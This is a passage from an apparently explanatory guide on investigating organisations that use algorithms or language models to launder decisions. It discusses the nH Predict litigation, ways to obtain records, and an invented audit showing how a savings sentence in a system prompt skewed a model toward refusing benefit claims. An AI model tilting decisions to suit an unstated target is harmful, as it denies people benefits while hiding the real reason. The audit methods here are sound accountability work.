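Prose also makes it easy to give everyone a different explanation. The 50 refused families in the example might each receive a letter giving a reason that is true of them, such as distance for one family and the child's age for another. This resembles LaundryML's individual explanations but doesn't require searching for rule lists. The auditor would have to collect many letters and check whether the stated reasons separate refused families from approved ones. Complaints would separate them perfectly among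 families with 10 points or more, but the auditor could discover that only with a record of complaints.

The agency may not need to ask for a false explanation. Suppose its scoring program refuses a family, and a language model then writes the letter from only the application and the result. The model has no information about the rule on complaints, so it can only offer a plausible reason. Its chain of thought could be completely faithful to how it wrote the letter and still contain nothing about why the program refused the family. A cryptographic proof could confirm which model wrote the letter and from what prompt, but not whether the reason given is true.

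## How can outsiders obtain the records behind a company's algorithm?

The health agency's own files would probably reveal its secret rule against families that complain, even though a refusal letter won't. Someone requested and wrote the rule, and the program kept a list of the families it refused. Outsiders can sometimes get such records by suing. They can also use freedom of information laws against public bodies and, in Europe, a legal right to an explanation.

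### Which records to ask for

| Record | What it could prove about the nurse programme | What it would leave open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts, system prompts and output logs | Staff asked for reasons to close it, or ran the model ten times and kept one answer | Whether the director had already decided, if the prompts look neutral |
| Version history of a score | Staff changed the weights until the programme fell below the threshold | Who wanted that result |
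| Targets and performance reviews | Managers expected staff to follow the tool or reach a set number of refusals | Whether a target decided a particular case |
| Emails about changes | The director wanted closure before any analysis existed | Whether that wish affected the output |
| Contract with the vendor | The agency paid for a promised saving | Whether the tool ignored evidence to deliver it |

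These records are most useful together because their dates show the order of events. If an email announced the closure in March, a neutrally worded prompt from May looks less neutral, because the closure had already been announced. The contract may also show who holds the logs, possibly the vendor.

An auditor who tested only the software would miss staff targets. A manager can make an advisory tool binding, without changing any code, by punishing employees who depart from it. Patients accuse UnitedHealth Group, one of the largest American health insurers, of doing this.

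### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Many older Americans get Medicare, their public health insurance, from private insurers through Medicare Advantage plans. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth manages these patients' care after a hospital stay. Its tool nH Predict estimates how many days of care a patient will need by comparing them with about six million others in a database.

The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke a leg and an ankle in 2022 at age 91. UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*). The estate and other patients sued in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023.

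Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth set targets to keep nursing-facility stays within 1% of the days nH Predict projected, and that it disciplined and fired employees who departed from the projections, whatever the patient needed. Both allegations rest on reporting by the health news site STAT. Potter writes that naviHealth's internal documents showed the 1% target for 2023.

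UnitedHealth Group denies these allegations in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September. But it denies each paragraph of the complaint as a whole, and one paragraph covers the target, its purpose and the punishments together, so a reader can't tell whether the company disputes that a target existed or only what it was for.

Any target would constrain staff much more if it applied to each patient than if it applied to the average across a large caseload. For a projected stay of 17 days, 1% is about four hours, so a target for each patient would leave staff almost no discretion. With an average, one patient could stay an extra week as long as others left early. Staff would still be under pressure, but the tool would not fix any one patient's discharge date.

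UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a planning tool that helps staff arrange things like home care and safety equipment. According to the company, about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care, but only the 122 or so medical directors, who are doctors, can deny it. It says these doctors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

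However, according to the same memorandum, coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs care. At each review, a coordinator either extends the stay or refers the case to a doctor, who may end coverage. An earlier review gives the insurer an earlier chance to stop paying, so the tool could affect denials even if no doctor saw its estimate. UnitedHealth says coordinators set the schedule by their own clinical judgement, but the alleged target, if real, could have limited their freedom to do so.

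If the allegations are true, UnitedHealth engaged in an unusual kind of laundering by presenting a statistical estimate as a doctor's individual judgement. The health agency does the reverse, presenting a director's decision as a machine's analysis.

### Two weak numbers

The plaintiffs claim in their complaint that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". They base this on their belief that patients win over 90% of appeals, which UnitedHealth disputes. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the figure is weak evidence about the denials that weren't appealed. It also measures the insurer's decisions rather than the tool's estimates.

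The complaint adds that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but its footnote cites a study of a different market, the insurance plans people buy under the Affordable Care Act. For Medicare Advantage as a whole, Potter reports that patients appealed about 12% of refused requests for advance approval in 2023 and won more than 80% of those appeals. Appeals therefore overturned roughly one refusal in ten. The true share of wrong refusals could be much higher, but these figures don't measure it.

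The other number is better evidence. The *Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026) cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. UnitedHealth began using nH Predict in July 2019, which fits the plaintiffs' theory. But the company points out that the Senate report also discussed other automated tools, and says it doesn't use nH Predict for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals, so some of the rise may have other causes.

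### What the court ordered UnitedHealth to disclose

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the breach of contract claims proceed because UnitedHealth's plan documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The case is therefore about who made the decisions, not whether the denials were medically right, and UnitedHealth could win or lose regardless of how accurate nH Predict is.

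This affects which records the plaintiffs can get, because American discovery covers only material relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the case. UnitedHealth had produced more than 5,500 documents by February 2026 but called many of the remaining requests a "fishing expedition". The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), which Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins issued on 9 March, required the company to hand over:

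- documents on nH Predict's design goals and expected benefits, and on whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions
- records of how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators and medical directors, back to November 2017
- documents on the purchase of naviHealth that concern care after hospital or the savings UnitedHealth expected from it
- the internal AI Review Board's records on nH Predict, and the names of its members
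- documents on government investigations into the use of AI for these claims
- the names and contact details of staff involved in ending coverage for 300 patients

Elkins found coordinators' performance measures directly relevant, rejecting UnitedHealth's argument that they were irrelevant because coordinators can't deny care. She also ordered the company to produce policies and training materials going back to January 2017, more than two years before it started using the tool. The plaintiffs can now compare how staff worked before and after it adopted the tool.

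The order doesn't specify how to choose the 300 patients. That could matter because experiments on fairness audits have shown how a company can select a flattering sample. UnitedHealth had offered records for a random sample.

Elkins let the company withhold nH Predict's source code, data, rules and medical guidelines because she was not persuaded that they were relevant to the contract claims. This is reasonable if the question is whether doctors made the decisions. But without the program, the plaintiffs' experts can't run old cases through it or check whether someone tuned the estimates to be short, so they will have to rely on what the designers wrote about their goals.

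A message telling a coordinator to end a stay because the projected date had arrived would be far stronger evidence than a document about expected savings, which would not prove much by itself. UnitedHealth notes that Congress created Medicare Advantage partly to control costs, and a company can want to save money and still assess each patient honestly.

### Where the case stands

UnitedHealth had 21 days to produce the records, and the court later granted an extension that the plaintiffs did not oppose. The two sides then fought over the bids in which UnitedHealth tells the government what its Medicare plans will cost. The plaintiffs want the bids because they argue that customers overpaid for a promised human review.

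According to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the company would not respond to these requests until the plaintiffs accepted a new defence, the *filed-rate doctrine*, which generally stops customers from challenging a price that a regulator has approved. Elkins allowed the defence on 1 September. The defence may give the plaintiffs a reason to ask for more records, since they say they would have investigated what UnitedHealth told regulators.

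In May, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class certification, which would let them sue on behalf of patients nationwide. The court expected the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. Those dates have probably moved, because Elkins asked the parties in September to propose extensions, and Georgetown Law's list of filings shows a new scheduling order on 18 September. The list shows no ruling on a class by then. No court has decided whether nH Predict, rather than doctors, ended anyone's coverage.

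### Cigna and Workday

In a California lawsuit over a system called PxDx, a doctor's approval is itself the issue. PxDx checks whether the diagnosis on a claim matches the treatment. Potter reports that the complaint alleges PxDx let doctors at the insurer Cigna deny claims in batches at about one a second. Cigna has called PxDx a simple sorting tool that speeds up payment and has said the review happens only after patients have received treatment.

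In a lawsuit over denied medical claims, the most valuable record may be a log of when a doctor signed each denial. If a doctor signed 60 denials in a minute, the log would be enough to show that the doctor had not read the files, and the plaintiffs wouldn't need emails or source code. The log wouldn't show that the denials were wrong, since a fixed rule can correctly reject a claim in a second. But if the company promised that a doctor would review the claims, it can't defend itself by showing that its rule was good.

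The Cigna case is also still at the class stage. The US District Court's *Minute Order* (2026) set 15 October 2026 as the deadline for the plaintiffs' motion and 23 December for Cigna's response.

Suing the vendor can help because no single employer would have the records to show a pattern across applications to many employers. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and got none of them, and that one rejection came at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. Workday denies discriminating and says its customers make the hiring decisions. In 2024 a federal judge let Mobley sue Workday on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent, and in 2025 she let his age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants.

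### Trade secrets

Companies often refuse to disclose an algorithm because it is a trade secret. The UnitedHealth plaintiffs allege that when patients and doctors asked for their nH Predict reports, staff told them the information was proprietary. UnitedHealth denies this.

In an American lawsuit, a party usually can't withhold a relevant record just because it's secret. The judge can issue a protective order that limits who may read it, sometimes to lawyers and their experts. The defence got the New York DNA program's code on those terms. The Minnesota order left out nH Predict's code because the court found it irrelevant, not because it was secret.

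However, a protective order can keep the evidence from everyone outside the case. Even a patient suing another insurer over the same tool may have to start again. Humana, for example, faces a separate lawsuit in Kentucky over nH Predict.

### Lawyers and chatbots

American law also protects confidential communications in which a client seeks legal advice, and material prepared for a lawsuit. UnitedHealth Group argued that lawyers almost always direct its internal investigations, which makes the results privileged. This protection gives a company a reason to commission any awkward review of an algorithm through its lawyers. But the privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, so sending an existing version history to a lawyer doesn't shield it from discovery.

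In February 2026, two US courts ruled on whether the opposing side could obtain a litigant's conversations with an AI model. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff in New York held that prosecutors could use a fraud defendant's exchanges with Claude about his defence. He reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer, that its maker's privacy terms did not promise confidentiality, and that the defendant's lawyers had not told him to use it. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a magistrate judge in Michigan refused to make a self-represented plaintiff hand over her ChatGPT material. He treated it as her own preparation for the lawsuit, and held that typing it into a chatbot did not disclose it to her opponent.

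The rulings are in some tension, and neither binds other courts. But neither would help the health agency's director, who used a model for ordinary business, not to prepare for a lawsuit. The director would have a better argument if the agency had expected parents to sue and its lawyer had written the prompts.

### Logs that no longer exist

An organisation must generally keep relevant records once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. Before then, it can usually delete them on a routine schedule. If the agency's logs expire after 30 days and a family learns about the model after 60, the evidence may be gone without anyone having broken a rule. When a party loses records it should have kept, federal judges can impose the harshest penalties only if that party meant to deprive the other side of the evidence. Such intent is hard to prove, as the humanities grants case showed.

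Courts can stop a company from deleting records if someone asks in time. In May 2025, a judge hearing copyright claims against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. The order lasted until September and covered the conversations of vast numbers of people uninvolved in the dispute. The court later made OpenAI hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

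Parents who suspect laundering should write to the agency and its vendor early and ask them to keep the system prompt, the exact model version and settings, and every output, including the ones they didn't use. If the vendor retires the model, nobody may be able to run the prompt again.

### European rights to an explanation

In the European Union, a person can demand an explanation of some automated decisions without suing. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit inadequate. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data.

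The court said a complex formula would not be enough, because she had to be able to understand the explanation. It suggested a company might show how far different data would have changed the result. This is an evidence-change test, but the company runs it on its own algorithm and could choose a flattering example. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. A country can't simply exempt trade secrets from the right.

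The right covers decisions made solely by automated means that seriously affect someone. A company can't always avoid it by having a person sign the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that a score can count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A European judge considering a tool like nH Predict would probably ask how much the doctors relied on it, as well as who signed the decision.

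The EU's AI Act also requires "high-risk" systems, including those that authorities use to decide who is eligible for public health services, to record events automatically. The organisations that supply and use these systems must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. People seriously affected by a decision can ask for the main reasons for it and the part the system played, but the Act doesn't entitle them to the logs.

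The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the requirements for such systems, including logging, until as late as 2 December 2027. A family seeking a log from late 2026 would first have to check whether the delay had taken effect.

These European rights would help a family refused a nurse, but not parents who objected to the closure of the whole programme, because closing a programme isn't a decision about one person's data. Those parents would have to use a freedom of information law. The researchers who requested ICE's scoring rules that way waited more than three years and had to sue.

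## How would an investigator test a suspected case from start to finish?

Once an investigator has the records, they can combine the separate tests into a single procedure. In the invented example used here, an agency had a language model review 2,000 claims for a disability benefit. The model recommended refusing 1,840 of them (92%), staff followed the recommendations, and the agency announced that an "independent AI assessment" had found most claimants ineligible. The system prompt contains the published eligibility rule, followed by "The agency expects this review to deliver savings." The investigator has permission to rerun the model.

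The investigator should secure the records first, because an agency that learns of an awkward result can change the prompt or let the logs expire. The investigator should then plan the tests before running any, because someone who suspects laundering has a conclusion in mind and could keep testing until something confirmed it. The next step is to measure how much the model's answers vary when nothing in the setup changes, since without that figure nobody can tell whether six changed decisions are many or few.

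### Securing the system

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives outside evaluators joint advice from nine countries and the European Union. It recommends keeping full logs of inputs and outputs and recording the model version, provider, code version and all settings. The guide is mainly about measuring what models can do and does not cover how to interpret results, but its advice on records suits this kind of investigation well.

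An investigator can easily copy a prompt incompletely, because software may add text that nobody at the agency typed. *Dating the Model* (2026) found that a hidden date in the system prompt affects results, so the investigator needs the date on which the model reviewed each claim. Some systems also show the model similar past cases. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) tests how much wrong outcomes in such cases affect new decisions. If the benefits system does this, the investigator needs the past cases too, since old refusals could influence the model as much as a sentence about savings.

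An investigator would check statistics in the prompt just as closely. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) audited three AI systems that decided what customers should get after complaining about US financial companies. The prompt stated that about 3% of past complaints had ended in a payment, and Priest warns that all the results depend on a prompt containing such figures. An agency could write "about 92% of claims fail" in its own prompt, and it would look like background information.

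The exact model version matters because providers update their models. According to *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025), OpenAI promises not to change a "pinned" version in ways that affect its outputs. If the agency's software requested only the latest version, the investigator may be unable to test the model that reviewed the claims.

### Fixing the tests in advance

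The investigator now writes down which files to test, what to change in them, how many times to run each one, which statistic to calculate, and which results would clear the agency. Here the plan is to draw 200 of the 2,000 claims at random and use the same 200 throughout. The investigator tests the software on a few claims outside this sample, so that fixing a bug doesn't reveal any results early.

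Priest saved each plan in a version-control system before the data for it existed, so outsiders can check that the plan came first. When a plan goes wrong, an investigator can change it openly. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) lists its departures from the original plan, including a dropped model and an abandoned human check, and labels the analyses devised later as exploratory.

Using the same files throughout prevents a mistake that Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found in their own work. When they tested five models for racial bias, rewording the instructions seemed to reverse the result. But in that part of the test, applicants with Black names and those with white names had different applications. Once both groups had the same applications, the apparent effect shrank from −0.32 points to −0.01.

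### How much do the answers vary by themselves?

Evaluators often set a model's "temperature" to zero, which makes it choose the most likely next word each time. This doesn't guarantee identical answers. *PromptResponse* (2026) cites an experiment by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs at settings meant to remove all variation.

The investigator runs the 200 untouched files 20 times each with the agency's own prompt. Two runs of the same file give different decisions 2% of the time, so two passes through the sample would differ in about four decisions. On average, two of these would change towards approval and two towards refusal, because both passes use the same files and prompt.

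As with a replayed scoring system, the runs should also reproduce the decisions on file, in this case about 98% of the time. If they match only 80%, the investigator should find out what is missing before testing.

Twenty runs are worth doing because a handful can mislead. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* picked 65 requests as close calls because a model had approved each one between 25% and 75% of the time over four decisions. Over 34 further decisions on each request, only 24 of the 65 stayed in that range.

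### Strengthening the evidence

For the evidence-change test, the investigator adds to each file the evidence listed as missing in the refusal, such as a specialist's report that the claimant cannot stand for more than ten minutes. Everything else stays the same.

Somebody has to check these edits, because a badly edited file might be refused correctly. In *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026), three reviewers independently compared 400 cases before and after an edit, without seeing the decision it was meant to produce, and 389 of the edits were correct. In the invented case, three benefits specialists check the edits the same way, and the investigator rewrites faulty ones until all 200 claims clearly meet the published rule.

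The model refused 184 of the 200 original claims, and 178 after the edits. All six decisions that changed moved towards approval, which would happen by chance only about 3% of the time, so the new evidence probably had some effect. But the effect is tiny, because all 184 refused claims should now be approved.

Working systems can respond to facts much more strongly than this. Priest had a model strengthen 200 complaints by adding a documented bank error and a financial loss, and made other versions with weaker facts. All three systems responded at least 49 times more strongly to the facts than to the complainant's writing style.

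There are still two innocent reasons why so few decisions might change. First, a yes-or-no answer can hide a change in the model's assessment. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, and one model's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted the candidate every time. So the investigator can also ask for a score from 0 to 100. If scores rise sharply but the refusals stand, the model is using the evidence but needs more of it to approve a claim.

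Second, the model may not notice the evidence. When Roy and colleagues gave models a checklist, detection rates for missing qualifications ranged from 26% to 87% across models. The next test helps rule this out.

### Removing the sentence about savings

For the instruction-change test, the investigator restores the original files and deletes the sentence about savings. Of the 200 decisions, 58 change from refusal to approval and 4 change from approval to refusal. McNemar's test, which looks only at the decisions that changed, gives

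(58 − 4)² / (58 + 4) ≈ 47

A value of 47 or higher would occur by chance less than once in a billion tries, so removing the sentence almost certainly made approval more likely. The refusal rate fell from 92% to 65%. The test doesn't show whether the 58 claimants were eligible or why somebody added the sentence.

Both prompts were tried on the same documents, so a test that compares two separate groups would be wrong here, as *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) explains for a similar comparison of prompts. The paper also recommends an exact version of McNemar's test when few results change, and that test gives the 3% for the six decisions.

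Deleting a sentence also shortens the prompt, so the investigator tries replacing it too. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compares strict, neutral and permissive instructions that differ by a single added passage. In the benefits version, the investigator replaces the sentence with "The agency reviews its procedures every year" in one run and "The agency expects to pay every eligible claimant" in another. The first replacement gives 128 refusals, almost the same as deleting the sentence (130), so the prompt's length doesn't explain the change in refusals.

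Finally, the investigator runs the strengthened files without the sentence. The table gives the number of refusals among the 200 claims.

| Files | Savings sentence in the prompt | Savings sentence removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original evidence | 184 | 130 |
| Strengthened evidence | 178 | 38 |

Without the sentence, the same new evidence prevents 92 refusals, compared with 6 when the sentence was in the prompt. The model can evidently use medical reports. It still wrongly refuses 38 claims that meet the rule, so it would be a poor tool even with a neutral prompt.

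### Four innocent explanations

The agency will probably offer other explanations for the 92%. The plan should state in advance what evidence would count for or against each one.

| Explanation | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The claims were weak | People who don't know the model's decisions also refuse about 92% | They approve many claims that the model refused |
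| The published rule is strict | People applying the rule refuse the strengthened claims too | The strengthened claims meet the rule, but the model refuses them |
| All models tend to refuse | A second model refuses about as many with a neutral prompt | The second model refuses far fewer |
| The decisions vary at random | Repeated runs change as many decisions as the tests do, equally in both directions | The tests change many more, mostly in one direction |

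The investigator checks the first two explanations with a blind human review. Experienced caseworkers from another office receive 60 original and 60 strengthened files, taken from different claims and shuffled together. They know the published rule but not the model's decisions, which files contain edits, or what the investigator suspects. They refuse 37 of the 60 original claims (62%) and 3 of the strengthened ones.

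The agency's first explanation is therefore partly right, since most of the claims were weak. But weak claims explain a refusal rate of roughly 62%, not 92%. The strengthened files also show that the caseworkers weren't approving or refusing everything regardless of the evidence. Priest used a similar check, accepting an AI fact-checker only if it caught at least 80% of deliberate changes.

A strict rule can't explain the gap either, because the caseworkers applied the same rule. The agency might reply that it used a stricter standard than the one it published. That would explain some refusals, but the agency would then have to explain why it hadn't told claimants.

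A bias common to all models is plausible. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models leaned towards answering "no", whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement. If the agency's prompt asks "Is this claimant eligible?", this bias would produce refusals that nobody intended. The models in that study are old, but *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found biases linked to the form of the answer in ten frontier models, and these biases differed from model to model.

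The investigator therefore rewords the question neutrally, asking the model to choose between "meets the conditions" and "does not meet the conditions" and alternating which option comes first. The model refuses 90% of the original claims with the savings sentence and 63% without it, so the yes-or-no format explains very little of the difference.

A second model, from a different company, refuses 58% of the original claims with the neutral prompt and 70% when the savings sentence is added. The second model also responds to the sentence, but it doesn't generally refuse nine claims in ten. The agency is still responsible for the sentence's effect because it put the sentence in the prompt.

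If the second model had also refused 92% with a neutral prompt, the investigator would have needed the human review to tell whether both models were right or shared a bias.

Random variation is the easiest explanation to reject. Repeated runs changed about four decisions in 200, split evenly between the two directions, while deleting the sentence changed 62, nearly all towards approval.

### Why one test isn't enough

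Each test alone leaves room for another explanation. Six changed decisions in 200 might mean that the model can't interpret medical reports. A split of 58 to 4 could come from a model that weighs evidence properly but requires a little more of it when told about savings. The human review shows that many refusals were probably wrong, but error-prone software could also cause that.

The strongest pair of findings comes from the evidence-change and instruction-change tests on the same files. With the savings sentence in the prompt, much better evidence hardly changed the decisions, but removing the sentence changed many of them, turning 58 refusals into approvals. Neither a strict rule nor a model easily swayed by anything in its prompt would explain both findings. The rule was still in the prompt when the refusals became approvals, and an easily swayed model should also have responded to the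 new reports.

This pair shows that the wish for savings largely overrode the evidence. It doesn't show that the agency had already decided on the refusals, because someone could have added the sentence without thinking.

### When did the agency decide?

For that, the investigator builds a timeline from dated documents:

- **12 January:** A finance paper counts on savings from refusing nine claims in ten.
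- **2 March:** A manager adds the savings sentence to the system prompt.
- **5 March:** After a trial on 50 claims, the manager writes, "Much closer to where we need to be."
- **9 to 13 March:** The model reviews the 2,000 claims.
- **20 March:** The agency announces the result of its "independent AI assessment".

The finance paper could be an honest forecast. To check, the investigator looks up what share of claims staff refused before the agency used the model. If it was about 90%, the finance team was only forecasting the usual result. Here staff had refused 64% the year before, and nothing in the records explains why the finance team expected such a rise.

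The message of 5 March is the most damaging document, because in it the sender judges the trial by how close the result was to a target. If the message didn't exist and the finance paper had appeared on 16 March instead, the same test results would suggest a badly written prompt rather than a conclusion reached in advance.

Public auditors already expect agencies to keep some of these records. The UK's National Audit Office and audit offices in five other countries have produced a catalogue for auditing government AI that covers change control, which means managing and recording changes to a system. An agency that can't establish who added the sentence has failed a basic check, but this failure isn't evidence of laundering.

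Amnesty International's *Algorithmic Accountability Toolkit* (2025), a guide to investigating public-sector algorithms, recommends comparing technical documents with the accounts of affected people. In this case, claimants who appealed could say whether staff looked at new medical evidence. The toolkit also suggests checking redactions, because agencies don't always apply them correctly.

### Reporting the uncertainty

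In its guide, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to report results with a measure of uncertainty, such as a standard error or a confidence interval. One reason is that common ways of reporting AI tests can rely on unstated assumptions and fail to quantify uncertainty accurately, according to *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* from NIST, the US standards agency.

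For the two main tests, the investigator could write:

- Removing the savings sentence lowered the refusal rate by 27 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 20 to 34).
- With the sentence in place, stronger evidence reversed 3% of refusals (95% confidence interval: 1.5% to 7%).

These intervals reflect the uncertainty from testing only 200 of the 2,000 claims. They may not fully reflect the model's variation between runs, so the investigator repeats the comparison five times and also reports the range, which is 25 to 29 points for the first result. The human review needs its own interval, because 37 refusals in 60 is compatible with a true rate from 49% to 73%, which is still well below 92%.

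The investigator should also report every test they ran, including those that found nothing, and correct for the number of tests, as the automated search for unstated biases did.

If the tests had found no effect, the investigator would need to say how large an effect they could have missed. Planting a known slant, such as "Refuse unless the evidence is overwhelming", would help to answer that, as it does in audits for hidden goals. Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of several sizes in their rankings and reliably recovered the large ones but not the small ones, which were the size in dispute.

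They also conclude that an audit "certifies the interface and wording it tests". The investigator's findings therefore apply only to this model version, prompt and set of claims. They would not support a headline that the model is biased against disabled people, or clear the same model for use by another agency.

If the result is applied to all 2,000 claims, it suggests that the model would have refused about 540 fewer without the sentence, with a plausible range of 400 to 680. The estimate doesn't show which claimants those are or which of them were entitled to the benefit, so the agency would have to reconsider all 1,840 refusals. People should do this rather than the model, because it wrongly refused 38 strengthened claims even with the sentence removed.
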